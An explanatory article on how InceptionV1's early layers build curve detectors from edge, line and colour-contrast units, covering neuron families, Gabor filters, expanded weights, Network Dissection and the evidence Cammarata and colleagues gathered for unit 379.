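# Neuron families and circuits in convolutional vision networks: how curve detectors are built from edges and lines

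## Convolutional networks, their units, and families of units

A convolutional neural network is a program that processes images through a series of layers, each made up of small pattern detectors. Programmers set the number and size of the detectors. Training then determines what each one detects, by automatically adjusting millions of numbers until the network performs its task well. A team mostly at Google built InceptionV1 in 2014 to identify the main object in a photograph from a list of a thousand names.

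InceptionV1 was trained only to name objects, yet its fifth layer contains ten detectors for curved lines and edges, each responding most strongly to curves at a different angle. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) point out that this is surprising, because an object's name is many steps removed from any curve, and conventional computer vision has arguably never solved the problem of finding curves in natural photographs. Researchers call the ten detectors a neuron family, meaning a group of detectors in one layer that respond to different versions of the same feature. Other families in the network detect edges, lines, colour contrasts and fur. The question is how such families arise and how a network builds one from another.

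### What a convolutional layer computes

A colour photograph enters the network as three grids of numbers, for the brightness of red, green and blue at each pixel. The arithmetic is easier to follow with a single grey grid, in which 0 is black and 1 is white, and a filter of nine numbers, called weights:

```
-1   0   1
-1   0   1
-1   0   1
```

To apply this filter to a patch of three by three pixels, the network multiplies each weight by the pixel under it and adds the nine products. If the left and middle columns of the patch are black and the right column is white, the sum is 3. If the patch is evenly white, the two outer columns cancel and the sum is 0. If the left column is white and the rest is black, the sum is −3.

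Next comes a constant, the bias, which training also sets. With a bias of −1 the three totals become 2, −1 and −4. This total, weighted sum plus bias, is the pre-activation. The last step is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, a rule that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The outputs are therefore 2, 0 and 0. The filter responds to an edge with its bright side on the right, and stays at zero both for a blank patch and for the reversed edge. (An output of zero hides how far below zero the total was, which is why people who study a detector closely often record its pre-activation as well.)

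Convolution means repeating this calculation at every position in the image with the same weights. In an image six pixels wide whose columns have brightness 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, the filter fits in four places across and outputs 0, 2, 2, 0. The outputs form a new grid, called a channel, with large numbers where the edge lies. A channel together with the filter that produces it is a unit, which many papers call a neuron.

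Because the weights are the same everywhere, an edge that moves to the right produces the same response further to the right. The design gives no such guarantee for rotations. If the edge is turned by 90 degrees, so that the top of the patch is black and the bottom white, each row of the filter contributes zero, the bias brings the total to −1, and the output is 0. A network therefore needs many filters to detect edges at many angles. Gorton (2024) notes in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* that some architectures build in rotation, but most, including InceptionV1, have to learn the filters for different angles in training.

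A layer with 64 filters turns the image into 64 channels, and the filters of the next layer run over that whole stack. In symbols, unit $o$ at position $p$ computes

$$z_o(p) = b_o + \sum_i \sum_d W_{o,i}(d)\, x_i(p+d), \qquad y_o(p) = \max(0,\, z_o(p)),$$

where $x_i$ is channel $i$ of the layer before, $d$ runs over the positions in the filter, $b_o$ is the bias, $z_o$ the pre-activation and $y_o$ the output. A filter of three by three positions over 64 channels thus has 576 weights. Between any two units in adjacent layers there is a small grid of them, saying how strongly the earlier unit, at each relative position, pushes the later one up or down.

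The receptive field of a number in a channel is the part of the original photograph that can affect that number. Receptive fields grow with depth, because a filter that covers three positions in one layer takes in everything those positions cover in the layer below.

Training uses gradient descent, which starts from random weights. For a batch of labelled photographs, it calculates whether a small increase in each weight would increase or reduce the network's errors. It then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the errors and repeats with the next batch.

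### The first five layers of InceptionV1

Szegedy, Liu and colleagues designed the network for the 2014 ImageNet challenge, a public image classification contest, and entered it as GoogLeNet (*Going deeper with convolutions*, 2014). It takes photographs of 224 by 224 pixels and has 22 layers with weights. The five layers nearest the input contain 1,056 units.

| Layer | Filter sizes | Units | Positions per channel | Widest receptive field, in pixels |
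|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 7×7 | 64 | 112×112 | 7 |
| conv2d1 | 1×1 | 64 | 56×56 | 11 |
| conv2d2 | 3×3 | 192 | 56×56 | 19 |
| mixed3a | 1×1, 3×3, 5×5 | 256 | 28×28 | 59 |
| mixed3b | 1×1, 3×3, 5×5 | 480 | 28×28 | 91 |

The grids shrink because the filters of conv2d0 move two pixels at a time and because max pooling follows both conv2d0 and conv2d2. Max pooling replaces each 3×3 neighbourhood of numbers in a channel with the largest of them, and it also moves two places at a time. A 1×1 filter, as in conv2d1, covers a single position, so it can only mix the channels at that position.

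The last two layers in the table are called "mixed" because each has four parallel branches that take the same input. Three branches apply 1×1, 3×3 and 5×5 filters respectively, and the fourth pools before applying 1×1 filters. The network stacks the four outputs into one set of channels, which gives 64 + 128 + 32 + 32 = 256 units in mixed3a and 128 + 192 + 96 + 64 = 480 in mixed3b. Szegedy and colleagues wanted the network to process visual information at several scales at once and then combine the results.

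Large filters over many channels need many weights. In mixed3a, applying 32 filters of 5×5 directly to the 192 incoming channels would take 153,600 weights. The designers therefore added a bottleneck before these filters, a layer of 1×1 filters that reduces the 192 channels to 16. The two layers together need 15,872 weights, about a tenth as many. The 3×3 branches also have bottlenecks, but wider ones.

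Bottlenecks are a nuisance for anyone who wants to know how a unit in mixed3b depends on the units of mixed3a, because the two never touch directly. The usual remedy is to work with expanded weights, which come from multiplying the bottleneck's weights by those of the convolution after it. Suppose an earlier unit feeds two bottleneck channels with weights 0.5 and −0.2, and a later unit reads those channels, at one position of its filter, with weights 2 and 1. Multiplying along each route and adding gives 2 × 0.5 + 1 × (−0.2) = 0.8. In general,

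$$W_{o,i}(d) = \sum_b B_{o,b}(d)\, A_{b,i},$$

where $A$ holds the weights into the bottleneck and $B$ those out of it. For a 5×5 branch the result is a grid of 25 numbers linking each earlier unit to each later one, as if the bottleneck were not there.

But the product ignores the ReLU inside the bottleneck. In the example, the −0.2 matters only while other inputs keep the second bottleneck channel above zero. Once that channel is at zero, it cannot go lower, so the earlier unit's real effect is 1.0, not 0.8. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) acknowledge this omission in *Zoom In* but still think it is usually better to look at the product. Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) give a reason in *Visualizing Weights*: a bottleneck compresses so much into so few channels that each channel often carries several unrelated signals, which makes its weights hard to interpret on their own.

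The same method can be applied across several layers, but the result can be seriously misleading. Voss and colleagues describe a unit in mixed3b, number 345, that responds to object boundaries where fine texture changes to coarse texture, in either direction. A fine-texture unit in conv2d2 strongly influences it by two routes, one for each direction. On any given side of the boundary, one route excites unit 345 and the other inhibits it. The two routes cancel when the weights are multiplied together, so fine texture appears from the expanded weights to have no effect on unit 345, when in fact it does. A strong, orderly pattern in expanded weights is therefore good evidence of a connection, but the lack of a pattern is only weak evidence that there is no connection.

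### Finding out what a unit detects

After training, a unit has an index number but no description of what it detects. Olah and colleagues list seven kinds of argument, drawing on four tools, that a unit detects a particular feature, such as curves.

Feature visualization computes an image that excites a chosen unit as strongly as possible. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, start from random noise, calculate how changing each pixel would affect the unit's response, adjust all the pixels slightly to increase it, and repeat. Without restrictions on the search, this produces fine-grained noise that excites the unit strongly but in which a person can make out very little. One remedy is to penalise abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels. Another is to shift, rotate and rescale the image at random by small amounts before each step, so that only patterns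 that still excite the unit after these changes build up. A third is to search only among images that a trained generator can produce. This gives the most lifelike pictures, but makes it unclear which parts are due to the unit and which to the generator.

The method is valuable because it shows what causes a unit to respond. Every mark in the finished image is there because it raised the unit's response. But the method normally gives only one extreme example. For unit 143 of mixed4a, the layer after mixed3b, the plain procedure produces an image with two eyes and downward curves, and a viewer would take the unit for a detector of the tops of dogs' heads. When Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert made several images at once and penalised similarity between them, some had no eyes and one had upward curves, but all had fur texture. Photographs supported this finding, including one of a spoon with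 roughly the colour and texture of dog fur.

Those photographs are dataset examples, the second tool. The researcher runs many real images through the network and examines them in order of how strongly the unit responds. The whole range is informative, since a unit may respond weakly to something quite unlike what excites it most. Dataset examples show what excites a unit in practice, but when several features appear together, they cannot easily show which one causes the response. In a 2020 talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah gave the example of unit 409 in mixed4b, whose top photographs all show dogs' heads. Those photographs would look the same if the unit detected only snouts, or a kind of fur found only on heads. The feature visualization contains snout, eyes and fur in a head-like arrangement, which suggests that the unit detects the whole head.

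A tuning curve is a plot of a unit's response while one property of the stimulus changes, such as its angle. The method comes from the study of vision in animals. The experimenter can rotate a photograph step by step or draw the stimulus from scratch. Drawing gives much better control, because a drawn curve has exactly the angle, radius and colour that the experimenter chose, whereas photographs rarely contain clean curves and do not come with labels for their angle and radius. However, drawn stimuli test only what somebody thought to draw. Cammarata and colleagues modelled their drawings on experiments that had tested biological neurons for curve detection. Plotting the tuning curves of several units together can also show that the units form a family, if one unit's response falls as its neighbour's rises. Olah and colleagues credit the vision scientist Brian Wandell with criticising them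 in 2019 for not using tuning curves, and with impressing on them the importance of families.

The grid of weights between two units is easy to display as a small picture. One colour marks positive weights, through which the earlier unit excites the later one, and another marks negative weights, through which the earlier unit inhibits the later one. People have long displayed the first layer of vision networks this way. The weights in that layer connect to the red, green and blue channels of the input image, so a filter of conv2d0 is a colour image of seven by seven pixels, and a striped filter plainly detects stripes.

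Past the first layer, a reader can't interpret a weight of 0.8 from channel 57 to channel 379 without knowing what the two channels detect. Voss and colleagues compare this to reading a compiled computer program, which keeps the instructions but loses the variable names. An instruction that adds two stored values makes sense only once someone has worked out what each value stands for. Feature visualizations serve as substitute names, which is why diagrams in this literature usually show a small image where one would expect a number.

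The weights can help establish what the units are without circular reasoning, because the other three tools need no knowledge of the weights. A researcher can first use those tools to identify an earlier unit as a detector of short lines and a later one as a detector of curves, and then check whether the weights between them are positive along the path of a curve. If they are not, at least one identification is in doubt. Olah and colleagues add a more demanding test, which is that someone who understands a circuit, meaning a set of units and the weights that connect them, should be able to predict what will change when they edit a weight.

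The number of weights makes them hard to study in practice: a single unit in the 5×5 branch of mixed3b has 6,400 expanded weights from mixed3a. Researchers look at the largest and leave a long tail of small ones unexamined, and Voss and colleagues say they do not know how much the small ones matter.

### Sorting 1,056 units into families

The glossary of *Zoom In* defines a family as a set of features in one layer that detect small variations of the same thing. Curve detectors vary in the angle they detect, while other families vary in colour or in the fineness of a texture. Because a family must be within one layer, the smaller curve-preferring units of conv2d2 and mixed3a count as separate families, even though the curve detectors of mixed3b depend on them. Units are grouped by what they detect rather than by the parts they are built from, so a unit for circles or spirals may rely heavily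 on curves without being a curve detector.

The idea grew out of the Circuits thread, a series of articles that the online journal Distill opened in 2020. Its aim was to find out what happens if people go through the roughly 10,000 units of InceptionV1 one at a time, trying to understand each unit and its connections. The journal described the contents as early-stage exploratory research. By the time of the talk, Olah estimated that the group understood about 3,000 of the units quite well, including some 80 per cent of those in the early layers.

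As part of the project, Olah and his collaborators sorted all 1,056 units in the first five layers into families. The work began with Olah's resolve to spend at least a little time thinking about every unit in the network. They judged each unit by its feature visualization, its dataset examples, its weights from the previous layer, and how the next layer uses it. Their effort was very uneven, with whole articles on some families and only a few minutes on many units.

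Units are easier to sort into families in early layers than in later ones. The newsletter Dynamically Typed, in *Distill: Early Vision in CNNs*, reported that 85 per cent of conv2d0 filters belong to two simple families, one for edges or lines and one for contrasting colours. By mixed3b there are more than a dozen families, and many units fit none of them. Some of these units seem to be a step towards detecting a part of an animal's body but still respond to many other things, so they can't be described by a simple shape or a specific object.

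People had labelled units before, and by machine. According to *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), perhaps the first automatic method to do so for vision networks was Network Dissection. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, gathered a large set of images in which annotators had marked, mostly pixel by pixel, where each of 1,197 concepts appears. For every unit $k$ the method finds the regions $M_k$ where the unit's response is in its own top half per cent, and compares them with the regions $L_c$ that show concept $c$. The score is the overlap divided by the combined area, summed over the images:

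$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum |M_k \cap L_c|}{\sum |M_k \cup L_c|}.$$

A unit counts as a detector for a concept if its score for that concept is above 0.04. If several concepts pass, the unit gets the label of the highest-scoring one.

When Olah and his collaborators compared these labels with their own, they found that Network Dissection's best match for unit 372 of mixed3b was "cat", although on inspection the unit appears to detect whiskers pointing to the left. This could happen because whiskers lie on cats. If the regions that excite a unit all fall inside cats and fill a twentieth of the cats' area, the unit's score for "cat" is 0.05, which is enough to pass. The unit is then labeled "cat" unless the list contains something closer to whiskers. Network Dissection also weakly matched many apparent curve and boundary detectors in the same layer to objects that such an early layer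 could hardly detect.

Network Dissection's list of concepts is a bigger problem for the study of families than an occasional odd label. The list covers scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours, but has no category for simple shapes. When Bau and colleagues merged their sources, they also dropped distinctions of position such as "left" and "top". Ten units that differ only in angle would at best all receive the same label, which would not show that each responds to a different angle. Bau and colleagues knew that their list worked poorly for the early layers. They asked people to rate the labels for AlexNet, an older network, counting only units on whose meaning people already agreed. Raters accepted 71 per cent of the labels in the fifth layer and 37 per cent in the first.

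*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) also argues that overlap with a concept does not show that the unit plays any part in how the network handles that concept. The hand sorting is less open to this objection because it took into account what each unit receives and passes on. Newer labelling methods use language models to write free-text descriptions instead of choosing from a fixed list. But Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, find that labels drawn from a unit's strongest examples are still often too broad or describe something incidental, much as with the cat and the whiskers. It is also hard to tell good labels from bad ones automatically. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, showed that many of the usual scores hardly change even after drastic changes to the concept labels.

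Still, automatic labelling can be repeated on an altered network, which a person working from 1,056 pictures cannot do. Bau and colleagues used this to test whether single units are worth studying. They replaced the 256 units of AlexNet's fifth layer with 256 random mixtures of the same units, chosen so that no information was lost. The number of distinct concepts that matched a unit fell by 80 per cent. This is strong evidence that training tends to put recognisable content in single units more than in random mixtures of them, at least in that layer and for the concepts on that list.

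Polysemantic units are exceptions to this rule because they respond to two or more unrelated things. Unit 55 of mixed4e, for example, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues suspect that such mixtures come from superposition, the spreading of one feature over several units. Largely for this reason, researchers have since moved from studying single units to studying combinations of them. Gorton wrote in 2024 that researchers no longer favoured analysing individual neurons, and *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) describes the curve detectors of InceptionV1 as readings taken from a single continuous range of curve representations.

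Olah and his collaborators suspected that some of their families were real, but described many others as categories of convenience, or ones in which they had little confidence, meant mainly to help researchers find their way around the network. They left open whether a better taxonomy exists. Gorton's method offers a partial check on the families, because it groups features by how they respond to rotated and mirrored copies of the same image, without using the 2020 list. Applied to mixed3b, it produced clusters that largely match the families sorted by hand.

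## How the first layers detect edges, lines and small curves

The input to conv2d0 is the photograph with the average red, green and blue values subtracted, so zero represents an average pixel instead of a black one. Each of the layer's 64 filters covers seven by seven pixels in three colours, so it has 147 weights. The two main families are Gabor filters, which respond to edges and fine stripes, and colour-contrast filters, which respond where one colour meets another.

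### conv2d0: Gabor filters and colour contrasts

A Gabor filter is a small patch of stripes that fades out towards its rim. Its formula multiplies a wave by a Gaussian, the bell-shaped curve of statistics:

$$g(x,y) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{x'^2 + \gamma^2 y'^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi x'}{\lambda} + \psi\right),$$

$$x' = x\cos\theta + y\sin\theta, \qquad y' = -x\sin\theta + y\cos\theta.$$

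Here $x$ and $y$ give a pixel's position relative to the centre of the filter. The angle $\theta$ turns the pattern, so that $x'$ measures distance across the stripes and $y'$ measures distance along them. At $\theta = 0$ the stripes are vertical. The wavelength $\lambda$ is the distance between the centres of neighbouring bright stripes, and the phase $\psi$ slides the stripes sideways under the bell. The width of the bell is $\sigma$. A wider bell fits more stripes, which makes the filter more selective for their spacing but less precise about their position. A $\gamma$ below 1 stretches the patch along the stripes.

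The phase makes the difference between an edge filter and a line filter. With a wavelength of 6 pixels and a $\sigma$ of 2, the middle row of a seven-pixel filter comes out like this:

```
ψ = −90°     0     −0.53   −0.76    0     0.76    0.53    0
ψ =   0°   −0.32   −0.30    0.44    1     0.44   −0.30   −0.32
```

The upper row responds to an edge with its bright side on the right, much like the three-by-three filter in the earlier example. The lower row responds to a thin bright line. On an evenly bright patch the upper weights cancel, but the lower ones add up to about 0.6, so uniform brightness would excite that filter a little. The textbook chapter *Filter Banks* notes that this problem goes away only when the bell is wide enough. Gradient descent adjusts the 147 weights separately, so the formula describes the pattern they tend to form but doesn't constrain them.

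The formula also helps explain why a layer might need so many angles. An edge filter shaped like the slope of a Gaussian prefers its angle only weakly, so two copies are enough. If $r_x$ and $r_y$ are the responses of the copies for left-to-right and top-to-bottom changes in brightness, the response at any other angle $\theta$ is the weighted sum $\cos\theta\, r_x + \sin\theta\, r_y$. *Filter Banks* shows that filters with a sharper preference for one angle need more copies, and that no weighted sum of this kind is exact for Gabor filters. A network that relies on Gabor filters therefore needs copies at many angles to keep the error between them small.

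Colour-contrast filters have one hue on one side and roughly the opposite hue on the other. Suppose the weights for red, green and blue are 1, 1 and −2 across the left half of a filter, and −1, −1 and 2 across the right half. A grey pixel has equal amounts of all three colours, so it adds nothing on either side, and the filter ignores edges between black and white. A yellow pixel (red 1, green 1, blue 0) adds 2 on the left, and a blue pixel adds 2 on the right. The filter therefore responds to yellow on the left of blue, and swapping the two colours makes the total negative.

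These filters vary in both hue and angle. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, point out that shifting every hue halfway round the colour wheel has the same effect as rotating the filter by 180 degrees. For example, rotating a filter for yellow left of blue by 180 degrees gives a filter for blue left of yellow. A family that covers every angle therefore needs only half the colour wheel.

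Gabor filters in this layer almost always come in pairs, with each weight in one the negative of the corresponding weight in the other. This is because the ReLU sets negative sums to zero, so one filter alone would lose all information about edges of the opposite polarity. If one filter in a pair gives a weighted sum of $r$, the other gives $-r$, and the next layer can recover $r$ (leaving biases aside) because $\mathrm{ReLU}(r) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-r) = r$.

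Shang, Sohn and colleagues (2016) tested this explanation in *Understanding and Improving Convolutional Neural Networks via Concatenated Rectified Linear Units*. For each filter in AlexNet, they found the filter most nearly opposite to it and recorded the cosine similarity between the two, which is −1 for exact opposites and 0 for unrelated filters. In the first layer the values were well below those for random filters, and they moved towards zero in deeper layers. They then built networks that pass on both $\mathrm{ReLU}(r)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-r)$ for every filter, so that the network no longer has to learn an opposite for each one. The pairs stopped forming in these networks, so the explanation is probably right. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, such a network with half as many filters also made slightly fewer errors than the ordinary one, 9.4 per cent against 10.2.

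In InceptionV1 both families are messier than the formula suggests, and messier than in most other networks, probably because the early layers were weakly trained. To adjust a weight in conv2d0, gradient descent has to trace its effect on the errors back through all 22 layers, and the signal can fade or become noisy on the way. Szegedy and colleagues worried about this when they designed the network, so they attached extra classifiers partway up to strengthen the signal reaching the lower layers. A later version of InceptionV1, trained with the software library TF-Slim, has much cleaner filters. It includes batch normalisation, which rescales each channel to a standard mean and spread during training. Olah and colleagues think this probably gave the first layer cleaner gradients, which is plausible, but they did not train two otherwise identical networks to check.

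### conv2d1: edges with either side dark

Because conv2d1 has 1×1 filters, it can only combine the outputs of different first-layer filters at the same position. The best-understood result is a family of complex Gabor units, named after the complex cells of neuroscience. Each responds to an edge at one angle, regardless of which side is dark, and responds nearly as strongly if the edge moves slightly.

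One filter followed by a ReLU could not respond more strongly to both an edge and its light-dark reversal than to a blank patch. Swapping light and dark changes the filter's weighted sum from $r$ to $-r$. With a bias $b$, the two outputs are $\max(0, r+b)$ and $\max(0, -r+b)$, and both are above zero only if $b$ is larger than $|r|$. But a blank patch, where the weighted sum is 0, then produces an output of $b$, which is more than one of the two edges produces.

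Two filters and a second layer solve the problem. A complex Gabor unit has positive weights from both members of an opposite pair, and if those weights are equal,

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(r) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-r) = |r|.$$

An edge with $r = +2$ gives 2 + 0 = 2. The reversed edge has $r = -2$ and gives 0 + 2 = 2.

Changes in position are harder to handle. The arithmetic is simplest for a patch of soft stripes with the same angle and wavelength as the filter, where every border between a dark and a bright stripe is an edge. If the stripes line up with the filter, $r = 2$. After a shift of half a wavelength, the bright stripes lie where the dark ones were, so $r = -2$ and the opposite filter responds instead. After a shift of a quarter wavelength, every stripe of the filter lies half on bright and half on dark, so $r = 0$, both filters give 0, and the unit does not detect the stripes.

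A second opposite pair fills the gap if its stripes are a quarter wavelength away from those of the first. For a shift $s$ the two weighted sums are

$$r_1 = 2\cos(2\pi s/\lambda), \qquad r_2 = 2\sin(2\pi s/\lambda),$$

so the second pair is at its strongest where the first gives nothing. The total $|r_1| + |r_2|$ is 2 at no shift, 2.83 at an eighth of a wavelength and 2 again at a quarter. It never drops to zero, but it does vary by about 41 per cent. Four pairs, spaced an eighth of a wavelength apart, would reduce the variation to about 8 per cent. Classical computer vision avoids it altogether by squaring: as *Filter Banks* describes, one adds $r_1^2 + r_2^2$, which here is 4 at every shift. A ReLU network has to make do with the approximation.

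Max pooling between conv2d0 and conv2d1 also helps, by an amount that depends on the width of the stripes. It compares neighbouring positions that are two pixels apart in the photograph. If vertical stripes have a wavelength of 8 pixels, the neighbours to the left and right are a quarter wavelength away, so when the filter in the middle gives 0, one of them gives 2, and pooling passes on the 2. The same happens for the opposite filter, so the sum of the pair rises from 0 to 4. With a wavelength of 4 pixels, the neighbours are half a wavelength away, so when the filter in the middle gives 0, they do too, and pooling doesn't help. Pooling can therefore cover the blind spot for coarse patterns, but fine stripes still need the second pair.

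This kind of tolerance discards spatial information, since the next layer receives the largest value but not which of the nine positions produced it. Szegedy and colleagues mention concerns about the loss of spatial accuracy, but observe that networks with max pooling have still done well at locating objects.

These simplified sums leave out the bias and local response normalisation, a step that scales responses down where other channels are strongly active. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) found that small errors in this step, in a widely used copy of the network, changed the network's behaviour significantly. Real complex Gabor units also draw on several filters at similar angles, and edges at right angles inhibit them. Their tolerance is not smooth, and barely visible changes in a stimulus can cause large jumps in their responses. Later families have the same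 weakness.

Complex Gabor units are an early example of a pattern that recurs throughout the network, which Olah and colleagues call "unioning over cases". The network first detects each version of something separately, then combines the detectors into a unit that responds to any of them. In the main example in *Zoom In*, InceptionV1 keeps separate units for dogs' heads facing left and right over three layers, then combines them in units that respond to both. Keeping the cases separate lets the network detect whether the parts are in the right places for a head facing that way, instead of using the cruder solution of responding to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout.

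The left-facing and right-facing dog units inhibit each other, which sharpens the contrast between them. This inhibition is unnecessary for opposite Gabor filters, because $r$ and $-r$ can't both be positive at the same position.

A first layer that computed $|r|$ directly would not need the pairs. Shang and colleagues tested networks whose units output the absolute value. These did better than ordinary networks on some tests with small images, but on ImageNet, the much larger collection on which InceptionV1 was also trained, they concluded that the size of a response without its sign is not enough. This makes sense because some other units of conv2d1 respond to gradual changes in brightness or to colour contrasts, and for these it matters which side is which. If the first layer keeps the sign, each later unit can use it or ignore it.

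Some units in conv2d1 are harder to sort into families. Olah and his collaborators could not place unit 44, for instance. Gorton applied a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a layer's activity as a sum of a few patterns from a large learned set, and found that unit 44 takes part in patterns of several kinds, namely brightness gradients at various angles, colour contrast and complex Gabor patterns. So even in the second layer, the complex Gabor family does not include every unit that helps to detect edges in this way.

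### conv2d2: lines, corners and small curves

The 3×3 filters of conv2d2 are the first that can detect how edges are arranged in space. Neighbouring positions in conv2d1 are four pixels apart in the photograph, so a conv2d2 unit combines nine overlapping patches, each up to 11 pixels wide, which together cover an area of 19 by 19 pixels.

About a quarter of the 192 units are line detectors. They prefer one longer line to the repeating stripes that excite a Gabor filter. The following weights, invented for illustration, connect a complex Gabor unit for horizontal edges to a detector of horizontal lines:

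```
-0.5   -0.5   -0.5
  2      2      2
-0.5   -0.5   -0.5
```

Suppose the complex Gabor unit outputs 1 wherever it finds a horizontal edge, and the line detector has a bias of −1. A line through the middle row gives 6 − 1 = 5. Horizontal stripes that fill the whole patch activate all nine positions and give only 6 − 3 − 1 = 2, because of the mild inhibition above and below the middle row. Trained line detectors seem to have this inhibition too.

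A small curve that touches the middle of the patch and bends away on both sides activates only the central position, which gives 2 − 1 = 1. Units in this layer typically respond moderately to incomplete versions of what they detect, because a weighted sum adds the contribution of each part separately. A bias of −5 would make the unit respond only to the full line, but it would then miss lines that are faint or partly hidden.

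Other shapes need edge units at several angles. In the sketch below, each mark shows the angle of edge that excites the unit at that position:

```
   line           corner         small curve

 .   .   .       .   .   .       .   —   .
 —   —   —       .   .   —       /   .   \
 .   .   .       .   |   .       .   .   .
```

The corner unit takes horizontal edges from the right and vertical edges from below. The curve unit takes a rising edge on the left, a level edge at the top and a falling edge on the right, and these straight edges together approximate an arch. Feature visualizations of the real units also show curves made of short, straight Gabor segments.

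One of the layer's two kinds of unit that respond best to curves is the concentric-curve unit, which responds most to several nested arcs that face the same way and have increasing radii, like part of a target. This is perhaps because the Gabor units that feed it respond to stripes as well as single edges, and stripes that bend become nested arcs. Researchers who studied concentric-curve units believe they help later curve detectors tolerate a wide range of radii, since each unit already responds to several.

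Combed-edge units respond to a line with several shorter lines sticking out of it at right angles, like the teeth of a comb. They also respond to curves, and the network uses them to build later curve detectors. Those detectors also have a weak preference for such teeth.

Both kinds are still imprecise curve detectors. Each responds to curves over one continuous range of angles, but also responds weakly to curves facing the opposite way. This may be because an arch and a bowl both contain rising, level and falling pieces, and differ only in where those pieces lie. If the edge units tolerate any shift in position, the two become harder to tell apart.

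Conv2d2 also contains one detector of very small circles, units that detect diverging lines, and many detectors of texture and colour. A few units respond to different textures on the two sides of their receptive field.

### How colour affects line detectors

Line detectors depend on colour as well as edges. Olah and colleagues traced the weights from colour-contrast units to line detectors in the next layer. They found that horizontal line detectors receive positive weights from units that respond to one colour above another, and negative weights from units that respond to one colour beside another. The signs are reversed for vertical line detectors.

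Line detectors use colour changes across a line as evidence for it, and colour changes along the line as evidence against it. For example, if the upper half of a patch is blue and the lower half yellow, the boundary is horizontal and the colour difference adds to the response of a horizontal line detector. If the left half is blue and the right half yellow, the boundary is vertical and the colour difference reduces that detector's response.

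A line detector responds to colour contrasts of any hue as long as the boundary has the right orientation, so blue above yellow excites it as much as yellow above blue. This is another union over cases, here over hues rather than over which side of an edge is dark. The detector can therefore pick up a boundary between two surfaces of similar brightness, which a detector limited to black and white edges would easily miss.

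### Triangles from lines in mixed3a

The network pools again between conv2d2 and mixed3a, so neighbouring positions in mixed3a are eight pixels apart. The filters of mixed3a can therefore combine whole lines, much as conv2d2 combined short edges, and some of them detect triangles. The inputs to these triangle detectors include ordinary line detectors from conv2d2 and others that respond to a line on one side of the receptive field. Each triangle detector has positive weights from lines at three different angles around a common centre, so it responds most strongly when all three sides are present.

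Like the line detectors, the triangle units respond partially to part of their preferred shape. Two sides that meet at a corner produce most of the response that a full triangle would. Later layers seem to rely on this. They often use the triangle units simply to detect several edges at once, or combine them with many other units to detect boundaries that bulge outwards. Triangles activate these units most strongly, but detecting triangles does not seem to be their main use in the network.

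## What curve detectors respond to

The ten curve detectors are in mixed3b, the layer after the one containing the triangle units. Cammarata and colleagues expected to understand them in a week but spent months on them. They chose curves because researchers disagreed about whether single units detect anything a person could name. Almost everyone accepts that the first layer contains edge filters, but many doubt that later layers contain detectors of ears or cars. Curves fall between edges and these objects, and they are easy to draw, which makes controlled experiments possible.

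It is fairly easy to show that when one of these units responds strongly, the image contains a curve. Cammarata and colleagues defend four claims that are harder to establish:

- Causality: the curve itself produces the response, not something that often accompanies curves.
- Generality: each unit responds to a wide variety of curves, over a broad range of radii and whatever their colour, brightness or texture.
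- Purity: the units are not polysemantic and have no second function of any importance.
- Joint coverage: the ten units together respond to curves at every angle.

Either of these claims could be true without the other. For example, a unit that responded to every sort of curve and also to bicycle saddles would be general but not pure. Most of the experiments with photographs used only unit 379, because some took a lot of manual work.

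### Photographs, from the strongest response to the weakest

Whenever Cammarata and colleagues applied feature visualization to a curve detector, they got a curve, even when they rewarded the procedure for producing varied images. This is evidence that curves cause the detector to fire, because the procedure keeps only marks that raise the response. It is also evidence that the detector responds only to curves, since a unit with two equally strong preferences should have produced two kinds of image. But the images don't show what excites the unit only weakly.

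On crops of ImageNet photographs, unit 379 has an average pre-activation of about −200, and its pre-activation rises above zero in only about 11 per cent of cases. Above zero, the frequency of responses falls exponentially as their strength increases, so strong responses are very rare.

Images sampled at random from each level of a curve detector's response change gradually from one level to the next. The strongest responses come from curves much like the one in the feature visualization. Weak positive responses come from imperfect curves that are too flat, at slightly the wrong angle, or flawed in some other way. Responses near zero come mostly from straight lines and images without arcs, along with some curves about 45 degrees from the preferred angle. The most negative responses come from curves more than 45 degrees from the preferred angle.

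To check this impression, Nick Cammarata labelled more than 800 images by hand without seeing the unit's responses. The team had drawn a fixed number of images from each 100-wide band of activation values, so that the rare strong responses were well represented. Cammarata labelled an image a "curve" if a curve at about the unit's preferred orientation spanned most of the image's width, and an "imperfect curve" if that curve had at least one significant defect. An "opposing curve" was more than 45 degrees off, and images without a curve were "unrelated". The four labels separated cleanly along the scale of responses, but many images that excited the unit were labelled "unrelated".

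The unit might have been responding to something other than curves, or the labeller might have missed some. To find out, Cammarata and colleagues used attribution, which splits a unit's response into contributions from earlier units. The pre-activation is a weighted sum, so the contribution of a mixed3a unit at one position is its output there multiplied by the corresponding weight. For example, an output of 30 with a weight of 2 adds 60, and an output of 20 with a weight of −1 subtracts 20. (Unit 379 lies behind a bottleneck, so the split is exact only if one ignores the ReLU there.) A list of thousands of contributions is hard to read, so the researchers took their absolute values and used feature visualization to compute an image that excites the same mixed3a units in the same proportions.

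The resulting pictures showed faint curves in many of the images labelled "unrelated". Cammarata had found such curves hard to judge, because after hundreds of images he began to see afterimages. The team concluded that in these cases the unit was better at detecting curves than he was. This is plausible, but the labels were meant to be an independent check on the unit, so a second person's labels would have been better evidence than pictures made from the unit's own inputs.

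Many of the photographs that most strongly activate unit 379 show clocks, so dataset examples alone can't rule out that it detects clocks. Attribution is more convincing here because it indicates that the curves in these photographs cause the response.

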